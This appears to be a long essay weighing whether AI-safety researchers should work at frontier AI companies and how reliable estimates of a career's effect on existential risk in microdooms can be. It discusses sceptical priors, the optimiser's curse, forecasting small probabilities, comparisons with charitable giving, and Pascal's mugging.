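In the autumn of 2026, several well-known researchers disagreed in public about whether people who fear AI should work for the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise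 on safety, but he expected the pressure to race to force companies to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that the risk is large. Nolan quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade, and reports his view that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger still works there, so he and Coxon differ over whether working at the company raises or lowers the risk.

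In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (October 2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit. He thinks safety efforts inside the companies aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and he rejects the claim that a responsible company or country has to win it. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire such people, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he can also offer them an alternative.

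Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes colleagues who felt trapped. They feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton left for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, partly because a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing.

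The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thinks no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, because it can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and because a world without it looks worse. He warns that anyone who imagines that world should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argues that if the company slowed down, rivals who don't believe in the risks would welcome their better odds of winning. Carlsmith is still less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, and one reader thought his essay made a complete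 case against taking the job.

Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good inside a harmful company. A simple example shows when this is true. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff either raises or lowers existential risk by 2 percentage points, and each employee is responsible for an equal share of that effect, or 4 microdooms. A safety researcher there also lowers the risk by 30 microdooms through research, while an engineer who makes the models more powerful has no effect beyond their share.

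| Role | Net reduction if the company raises the risk (microdooms) | Net reduction if the company lowers the risk (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 26 | 34 |
| Engineer | −4 | 4 |

The researcher lowers the risk in both cases, but the engineer's effect depends entirely on whether the company is good for the world. Coxon worked on making models more capable and Hubinger works on alignment, so Coxon could be right to leave even if Hubinger is right to stay. The researcher still has to compare jobs. If they could remove 28 microdooms at an independent institute, leaving would be better in the first case and staying in the second.

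80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, and advises people to avoid work whose main effect is to do so, with some exceptions. It gives little weight to the argument that someone else would take the job. The company presumably hired the person it expected to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, that person is likely to do more harm than a replacement would. Anyone who counts only 30% of their benefit as additional can apply the same discount to the harm, but this reduces both in proportion, from 50 and 45 microdooms to 15 and 13.5, so a job that does more harm than good still does.

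Staff also have a lot of money at stake, which makes it harder to judge their own work fairly. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. People who leave can deceive themselves too, for example about how much their protest will achieve. But some have clearly gained influence elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the widely read *AI 2027* report. It also credits current OpenAI employees with winning commitments from the company about its political activities.

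### Work with little potential for harm

Defenders of AI safety work have two good replies to the worry that it draws attention to AI. Sempere suggests choosing work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Sempere acknowledges that even harmless research can signal to others that AI will be powerful, but adds that this may no longer matter because people are already paying attention to AI.

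That was a reasonable guess when Sempere made it, and the case for it is much stronger now. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), and the heads of the leading companies joined the calls for a slowdown. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the discussion of extinction spread further than even seasoned commentators would have predicted. Investors already knew AI was valuable, since Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. One more safety researcher will therefore alert almost no one to AI's potential.

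A person choosing a career today can't undo the founding of OpenAI, so the harm from it belongs in an assessment of the field's past, not in an estimate of that person's effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to start another AI company or speed up an existing one. It is also weaker in biology, where a would-be attacker may know that pandemics are dangerous but lack one crucial detail that a newcomer could reveal.

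## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Nobody will ever find out whether a particular career lowered existential risk by 5 microdooms, lowered it by 500, or raised it. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and whether or not it does, nobody can observe what would have happened without that person. People who estimate the value of a career in AI safety therefore never get the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get from hundreds of days of weather.

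### What an experiment would need

As Sempere points out, a randomised trial would need many copies of the world, with the person at work in only some of them. An experimenter would need about 2.5 million worlds with the person and 2.5 million without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 19.9%, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a cut of 5 microdooms would take about 100 billion of each.

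People can measure earlier steps, such as whether a law passed, whether a developer adopted a technique or how many trainees found jobs in the field. The New Hampshire experiment on lobbying emails did this. Sempere doubts that such trials would work for most projects, because the samples are too small. Fellowships are more promising, since organisers can pool several years of applicants and compare those just above the acceptance cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so the fellowship probably explains any large difference in what they do later. Even so, Sempere thinks such natural experiments are unlikely to be feasible, and notes that few organisations in the field have used randomisation to estimate their impact.

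Suppose a fellowship follows 50 applicants just above its cut-off and 50 just below, and two years later 60% of the accepted group and 40% of the rejected group work in AI safety. With so few people, even a difference this large is barely statistically significant. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who were never near the cut-off and may account for most of the good the fellowship does. Someone would still have to guess how much each extra researcher reduces existential risk.

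Intermediate results can at least show that an estimate is wrong. The researcher in the earlier example assumed a 20% chance that AI developers would adopt a sound technique. If developers had adopted none of 20 comparable techniques, that figure would be hard to defend, because a 20% adoption rate would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

### Karnofsky's sceptical prior

Holden Karnofsky's GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that people should combine a rough estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before they saw it. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate applied a prior to its rankings by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer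 with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

Karnofsky's version for charities takes a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, and gives less weight to whichever is more uncertain. (Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.) For microdooms, where guesses differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to average the logarithms. With a prior centred on 5 microdooms and an estimate of 1,000, which is 0.1 percentage points, the result is

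5^(1 − *w*) × 1,000^*w*,

where *w* is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances, both measured in logarithms. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, *w* is one half and the result is the square root of 5 × 1,000, or about 71 microdooms.

| Spread of the estimate's errors, compared with the prior's spread | Weight on the estimate | Result (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
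| Half as wide | 0.8 | 347 |
| Equally wide | 0.5 | 71 |
| Twice as wide | 0.2 | 14 |
| Three times as wide | 0.1 | 8.5 |

If the 5 is the average of the prior, as it should be for an expected reduction, the result is an average too.

Many people already discount estimates that look too good, but Karnofsky complains that they choose the discount arbitrarily. For example, dividing an estimate of 1,000 microdooms by ten gives 100, which is close to right if the estimate is as uncertain as the prior, but seven times too high if the estimate is twice as uncertain.

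The adjustment depends on the prior, and Karnofsky admits that choosing one is difficult. Five microdooms is roughly what several earlier calculations give for an ordinary newcomer, but those calculations are also rough. The width of the prior matters just as much. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of ten and people's true effects typically vary by the same factor, the adjusted estimate is the 71 above. If true effects vary by a factor of only 2.5, it falls to about 10. Anyone who believes that a few researchers are vastly more effective than the rest therefore has a reason to discount a high estimate less.

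Toby Ord replied under the post that he agreed with the principle, by which someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought the bell curves in Karnofsky's model were wrong for some extreme cases, whether on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. He also noted that some health programmes do harm, which a logarithmic scale can't represent. Careers can also do harm, which the estimate of 71 microdooms leaves out for the same reason.

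The choice of scale also affects how much very large claims count. Karnofsky considers a claim whose typical error is as large as the claim itself. On an ordinary scale, with a prior centred on zero, a claim of size *X* is then worth only *X*/(*X*² + 1), so bigger claims count for less. Karnofsky likes this result because it protects people from anyone who simply names an enormous number. On the logarithmic scale, raising the claim from 1,000 microdooms to 100,000 raises the adjusted estimate from 71 to 707, unless the bigger claim is also more uncertain. The ordinary scale gives more protection, but it can discount large claims too heavily. A narrow bell curve fitted to typical medical researchers would make David Nalin's 500,000 lives saved look practically impossible.

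### The optimiser's curse

People compare the estimated value of several careers and choose the one that looks best, so the winning estimate is likely to be too high even if every estimate was unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 units too high.

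The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. If they are one unit apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by an average of 0.54. The original paper gave that average as 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007).

Suppose a student compares ten careers, each truly worth 5 microdooms, using estimates that are typically off by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will usually be around 170 microdooms. With 57 careers, it will be around 1,000, and the student will seem to have found a way to reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, even though no career is better than the others. The same thing can happen across a community if 57 people each estimate the impact of their own career and everyone remembers the highest number.

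The curse also biases choices towards the options that people know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects were equally varied. Half were "speculative", and the errors in their estimates were four times as large as those for the other, well-studied half. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the charity with the highest estimate overall.

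Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of weighted average as Karnofsky's. In titotal's simulation, it multiplied the estimates for well-studied charities by 0.8 and those for speculative ones by 0.2, and the adjusted ranking put the right kind first about 75% of the time. But titotal knew exactly how large the errors were, which nobody does for careers. The optimizer's curse is also weaker when options share the same mistake, so treating their errors as independent overcorrects. If an estimate has already been pulled towards a sceptical prior, a second discount for the same doubt would count it twice.

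None of this is a reason to avoid the option that looks best. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same prior, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, explains that the problem is expecting too much from the chosen option, even when it is a good choice.

### Who makes the estimates

Most people who publish estimates of a career's effect have a personal interest in the answer. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* was written by a Pennsylvania student who was choosing between that work and starting a business to donate the profits. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* was written to work out what an hour of its author's own time was worth, and concludes that five minutes of research saves a life on the middle estimate. Neither writer seems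 to have been trying to flatter themselves, and the student deliberately chose inputs that seemed modest. But someone whose calculation gives a tiny number may choose another career and never write about it. Bias can also run in the other direction, since a person who doesn't want to give up a comfortable job has a motive to conclude that AI safety research achieves nothing.

Organisations have similar incentives. Karnofsky argues that if donors rewarded the highest estimate regardless of the evidence, charities would gain by announcing large effects and keeping quiet about details that might lower them. In GiveWell's experience, the more its staff investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. That experience comes from global health, where estimates can be checked against trials. A training programme for AI safety researchers can truthfully report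 that most of its graduates work in the field without finding out how many rejected applicants do too.

People also copy numbers from one another, which can make one guess look like several. The student's post cited the forecasting group Samotsvety for a January 2026 forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. A member of the group replied that it had made no such forecast and that several articles online made the same mistake, all linking to a forecast from 2023. Anyone who checked the date by looking for a second article would have found several that agreed. The estimate that about 2,000 people work on AI safety may have a similar problem, since the people who gave it in conversation could all have heard it in the same place.

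Well-documented estimates can also share a source. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of biological catastrophe, treats the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as its "gold standard" for forecasts. This is a reasonable choice, and the report is open about how much the forecasters disagreed. But similar risk figures in the report and the tournament should be counted as coming from one source.

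Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. Suppose that five people each estimate a career's effect at 1,000 microdooms, and each estimate is as uncertain as the prior centred on 5. If their errors are independent, the combined result is about 410 microdooms. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared input, it is about 140. If four of them copied the fifth, it is 71, the same as from one estimate alone.

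### Forecasts of small probabilities

A career estimate usually starts from a forecast of the baseline risk, and it is hard to tell who forecasts small risks well. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance will nearly always look as right as one who gave it 0.001%. It would take about 3,000 independent events with 0.1% forecasts, none of which happened, to show with reasonable confidence that the forecasts were too high.

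An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in a personal comment that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". In the institute's survey of the public, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When a follow-up survey gave them examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. The employee expected a much weaker effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that a far weaker effect could still matter. If a change of wording lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of only a thousand, the entire risk would be less than 4 microdooms.

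The tournament's short-term questions offer some evidence about accuracy. On the 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The group medians were clearly more accurate than the individuals. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours the no-change rule.

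AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. But forecasters may improve with practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI researchers and superforecasters at first underestimated progress on AI tests. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, so that forecasters can learn from their mistakes.

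Evidence about longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years, and that people who argue about long-range forecasting tend to list only the successes or only the failures. *Long range subjective probability* analyses forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow political changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects. But specialists can learn from the several countries that have already acquired nuclear weapons, and there is no such record for human extinction.

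Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues confirmed in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the tournament's months of debate didn't settle the matter either. The format may be part of the reason. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and trying to follow other people's hasty notes, and one suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better format might have brought the two groups closer, but for now a person's estimate of their own effect can change eightfold depending on which group they believe about AI.

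Thorstad thinks the forecasts contain very little information. In *David Thorstad*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert, he points out that individual answers are "all over the place" and that skill at predicting the next year or two may not carry over to predicting human extinction. He also warns that one high estimate can dominate an average. If nine people put a risk at one in a million and a tenth person puts it at 10%, the average is about 1%. The median avoids this problem, and most of the tournament's published figures are medians. But 1% is the right estimate for someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be correct.

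### Choosing without a number

Thorstad says that governments and oil companies often plan for several scenarios when they can't put reliable probabilities on the distant future. A student could similarly learn skills that would be useful whether the main danger turns out to be AI or pandemics. But the student eventually has to choose one job. Someone who picks a biosecurity job because the effect of AI research is "impossible to quantify" has still guessed that it is the better choice, and nobody else can see what the guess depends on.

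Karnofsky would sometimes rather state an intuition openly than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. He admits that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily. A member of Samotsvety could correct the Pennsylvania student's figure for AI risk only because the student had published it and named its source, rather than reporting a vague feeling that the risk was fairly low. Intuition is also subject to the optimiser's curse, and titotal argues that ranking options by gut feeling adds another way to get the ranking wrong.

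Even a very rough estimate can rule an option out. For example, if the extinction risk from asteroids is under one in a million, a career spent reducing it can avert less than one microdoom. Sempere's price ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point could be anywhere from $400 million to $23 billion, but a project that costs $500 billion per basis point exceeds even the highest figure.

Close comparisons are less reliable. The Pennsylvania student suggests changing careers based on such a calculation only if one option looks at least five times better. An option that looks five times better is actually the better one only about 69% of the time if each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, the errors are independent, and nothing else is known about the two options. Under the same assumptions, an option that looks a hundred times better is the better one about 92% of the time. Two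 jobs in the same field are easier to compare because some of the errors cancel out. If the true risk from AI is 2% rather than 20%, a technical job and a policy job at the same laboratory might both be worth a tenth of what someone thought, but their ranking would stay the same.

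## Does it matter whether the figure is 0.1 points or a thousandth of that?

If an existential catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, a career that lowered its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. A career that lowered it by a thousandth as much, or one microdoom, would save 8,000. Very few doctors save that many people, so a career with even the smaller effect would be impressive. Which figure is right completely changes some decisions but doesn't affect others.

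### Compared with giving money away

Donating to global health charities is one of the cheapest well-studied ways to save a life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost at $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 a life, someone who gave away $2 million over a career in an ordinary well-paid job would save 400 people. Work on existential risk would match that by lowering the risk by 400 in 8 billion, or 0.05 microdooms.

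The break-even point is higher if whoever pays for the work would otherwise have funded the same charities. A $6 million career plus the $2 million in lost donations comes to $8 million, which would save 1,600 people, so the work must remove 0.2 microdooms to break even. The estimate for a newcomer to AI safety in several earlier calculations was roughly five microdooms, which is 25 times the break-even point. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is 5,000 times the break-even point.

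This comparison assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If half of existential risk consists of outcomes that kill few people, such as a permanent dictatorship, averting a microdoom saves an expected 4,000 lives instead of 8,000. It also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon, since most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100. And it counts all deaths equally, although a small child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average person.

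*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) made a more careful estimate by counting years of life. At the time there were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. On a simple calculation, immediate extinction would have deprived them of an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. The average cost was $9,200 per year of life, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is much less cost-effective than the best global health charities, but more cost-effective than some health care spending in rich countries.

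The $9,200 is an average of costs, so it gives a lot of weight to the cases in which the project achieves least. In the same model, each year's $1 billion saves an average of 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year of life.

Lewis also assumed that reducing risk costs nearly $800 million per microdoom. A $6 million career that removes five microdooms costs $1.2 million per microdoom and saves about 1.2 million years of life, at roughly $5 each. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. At that price, the $8 million would buy 80,000 years of life, so a career would break even by removing about 0.3 microdooms.

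Lewis thought these inputs were on the cautious side, and several commenters agreed. One supposed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $125 per life. Another pointed out that work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones, and wouldn't have been surprised if this made the work ten times as valuable.

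If only people alive now count, however, delaying a dangerous technology can lead to more deaths than it prevents. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Delaying AI to cut the risk by 0.1 points would then do more harm than good if the delay lasted longer than about seven weeks. This is a very optimistic view of what superintelligence could do for health, and someone who shares it would need to care about future generations to support a long pause.

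### What future generations add

Lewis's estimate leaves out everyone who would never be born. On a person-affecting view of ethics, leaving them out is correct, because it is good to make people happy but not to make more happy people. Many people who work on existential risk instead think that losing all future generations would be the worst part of extinction.

Bostrom's 2013 argument imagines that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point then saves

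10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives.

A millionth of a percentage point is a hundredth of a microdoom, the same as Sempere's lowest figure for an AI safety researcher. If Bostrom's calculation is right, a career that reduces existential risk by even a tiny amount does an enormous amount of good.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the value of a small reduction. People today can mostly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, and anyone who survives this century's dangers still has to survive later ones. If every century has the same risk *r* and contains *v* lives, an absolute cut of *f* in this century's risk saves

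*f* × *v* / *r* lives.

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, including this one, provided it survives this century. Bostrom assumes a billion lives per century, so five billion lives are at stake. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 50 lives in expectation, rather than Bostrom's 100 million.

A relative cut of 1% in this century's risk saves 1% of one century's lives, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Even removing all of the risk would add only one century of human life on average. An absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points, by contrast, is worth less when the risk is higher, because the world it saves will probably end sooner anyway. Thorstad notes that people who warn of very high risks may therefore be weakening their own case. But a high risk may also be easier to reduce, which would partly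 offset this.

Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. A rate of 1.8 barely changes that number. Thorstad accepts that such long projections could be wrong, but notes that better technology and shorter working hours have not stopped birth rates from falling so far.

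The table gives the expected number of lives each reduction would save under different assumptions. The rows with constant risk assume 10 billion lives per century.

| Lives at stake | 0.1 points | One microdoom | 0.01 microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 million | 8,000 | 80 |
| People alive now and 30 billion future people | 38 million | 38,000 | 380 |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 50 million | 50,000 | 500 |
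| Constant risk of 1% per century | 1 billion | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 100 million |

Whichever row is right, averting one microdoom saves more than the 1,600 lives that $8 million would save through global health charities. Averting a hundredth of a microdoom saves more than 1,600 lives only if one of the last two rows is right.

Thorstad's corrections most weaken the case for expensive programmes. Using a survey's estimates of biological risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated that their $250 billion health programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. With a 20% background risk in every century, Thorstad raises that to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, well above the $100 it costs to save a year of life through global health work.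 On the same assumptions, a $6 million career that removes five microdooms saves a year of life for about 24 cents. If it removes only 0.01 microdooms, the cost is $120.

### Will the danger ever pass?

Critics of Thorstad mostly reply that the risk won't stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, separates dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers that humanity may face only once. If people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, that danger may be over, and a friendly superintelligence or settlements in space might protect them from other dangers. The danger from superintelligence may also never arise, because building it may be impossible.

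The forum post gives a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low.

The exact chance of reaching Bostrom's future matters less than it might seem. A microdoom is worth 500 million lives if that chance is 5% and 10 million if it is 0.1%, which is still far more than the 50,000 it is worth with a constant risk of 20%. So Thorstad's low values hold only for someone who is almost certain that humanity will never become safe or that its future population will be small.

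Thorstad has good reasons to think lasting safety would be hard to achieve. To average a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have to offset a single century at 10% with a hundred thousand centuries of no risk. Every generation would have to cooperate, although each would bear only a tiny part of the harm from extinction. These reasons justify lowering the 5%, perhaps by a lot, but not to nearly zero.

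But the reply depends on very small probabilities. If someone has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, and there is a 0.1% chance that the survivors will go on to have a vast future, the combined chance is one in a billion. Many people distrust any argument that multiplies such a small chance by a number as large as 10^16.

### When is a chance too small to act on?

Philosophers call this worry Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's version of the story, a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but he maximises expected value, and the promised reward is large enough to outweigh his doubts, so he hands over the wallet.

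In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour retells the story with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming and that the brewery that makes his beer is developing the only vaccine. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the stranger asks him to buy him a pint. The descendant thinks the story has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, but ten quadrillion future lives would be at stake, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then raises the same kind of objection as Thorstad, that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still excellent value for £2.

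The stranger adds that every action has some tiny chance of saving or destroying humanity. Even a trip to the supermarket could lead to a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Anyone who takes such chances seriously will never stop thinking about them.

Some people think that AI safety work asks for the same kind of gamble. Its defenders often answer that an AI catastrophe is likely, so nobody is relying on a tiny chance. In April 2026, Thornley argued that this answer is wrong, using a different story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell gives you no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

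The relevant probability is therefore the chance that a person averts the disaster, rather than the chance of the disaster itself. An expected reduction in risk already measures the chance of averting it.

Thornley thinks the chance is high enough to justify work on AI safety, because the outcome is still undecided and most readers are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. This makes their chances much better than the stranger's in the alley. But a great many other people are just as close, and the argument gives no way to tell whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

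### One in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging if the chance is at least one in a million. One example is voting. In an election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between 1/N and 10/N. If people ignored chances below one in a million, the hope of deciding the result could never be a good reason to vote in an election with more than ten million voters.

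Lewis doesn't claim that every smaller chance is a mugging. The risk of being hit by a planet-killing asteroid is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are still glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

Other writers have put the threshold elsewhere, and the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists three proposals in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in two quadrillion, though he accepts that reasonable people may choose differently.

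| Threshold | Chance | In microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 6.9 |
| Lewis | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.0000000005 |

A career that cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points (1,000 microdooms) passes all four tests, but one that cuts it by five microdooms fails Buffon's and Condorcet's. For anyone who strictly applies either of those two thresholds, whether the work is worth doing at all depends on which figure is right.

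A strict threshold is hard to defend, however, because people can divide the same risk in different ways. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Similarly, five microdooms over a 40-year career is an eighth of a microdoom per year, so a person who applied Lewis's threshold to each year separately would never work, although the whole career passes the test.

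Lewis recognises this problem, using the example of crossing a road without looking. Doing it once adds a risk of serious injury of perhaps eight in a million, but doing it every day for a lifetime is very dangerous. Lewis therefore suggests the looser rule that people shouldn't dismiss a chance if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

Wiblin (2012) makes a similar objection about groups in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*. Under a strict threshold, one person might have to turn down a project while a hundred people considering the same project together should go ahead.

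Wiblin also compares existential risk with political campaigns. A volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and Wiblin had never heard anyone reject campaigning on principle because the chance was small and the possible benefit large. He guesses that a talented person who spends their life working on a global catastrophic risk has a chance ten to a hundred times smaller than the volunteer's, or between 0.001 and 1 microdooms. His argument for working on existential risk therefore doesn't depend on a figure anywhere near 0.1 percentage points.

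### A whole career on 50 in a million

One effective altruist accepted that a person working on AI safety might reduce existential risk by about 50 in a million, as in Jurkovic's model, but still thought it Pascalian to spend a career on AI safety. They wouldn't devote their life to a religion with a 50-in-a-million chance of being true, even if it promised an infinite reward.

Someone replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that people wouldn't normally call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if the average payout exceeded the ticket price. They also don't say this about voting, fighting in a war or campaigning for a policy that might prevent a nuclear war. The effective altruist answered that voting takes very little time, while a career takes a large part of a person's life, and that people who vote or enlist also have other reasons, such as wanting to do their part.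 It seemed sensible to the effective altruist to work on nuclear policy alongside other things, but not to devote a whole career to it.

Under standard expected value theory, if an hour's work is worth doing for a small chance of success, then 80,000 hours are worth doing for a chance 80,000 times larger, as long as each hour adds the same amount. But a person who isn't sure the theory handles small chances correctly can reasonably limit how much of their life depends on that theory. Such a limit would also rule out many admired careers, including some in medical research, where most people never make a major breakthrough. Medical researchers may still do plenty of good in smaller ways, and so may AI safety researchers if their techniques prevent ordinary accidents.

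Kosonen considers a stricter version of the objection, which she calls the No Difference Argument. According to this argument, an existential catastrophe may happen or not happen regardless of what a person does, and if the chance that their choice makes a difference is tiny, they should ignore it. She replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it, and launching enough of them would almost certainly work. If everyone who controls a system ignores tiny chances, nobody launches anything and the asteroid hits Earth.

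In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen concludes that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't undermine the case for protecting the long-term future. *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a forum post, gives her conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower extinction risk by at least one in 100,000. That reduction is large enough to act on if a movement decides as a group, although each person's share is tiny.

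A commenter under the summary objected that someone who cares only about results should compare the options they actually have, and that one person can't choose what the whole movement does. This is a fair objection to using the group's chance in place of one's own. But it doesn't justify the threshold, because the asteroid would still hit if everyone followed that rule.

A reader of Lewis's essay suggested instead judging a probability more by the evidence behind it than by its size. The reader would take seriously a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new telescope would prevent extinction if good astronomical data supported it, but a made-up number could be wrong by many powers of ten. Another reader said that the potential for such large errors was the real source of their anxiety, since an estimate for a year of AI safety research might multiply five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of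 ten.

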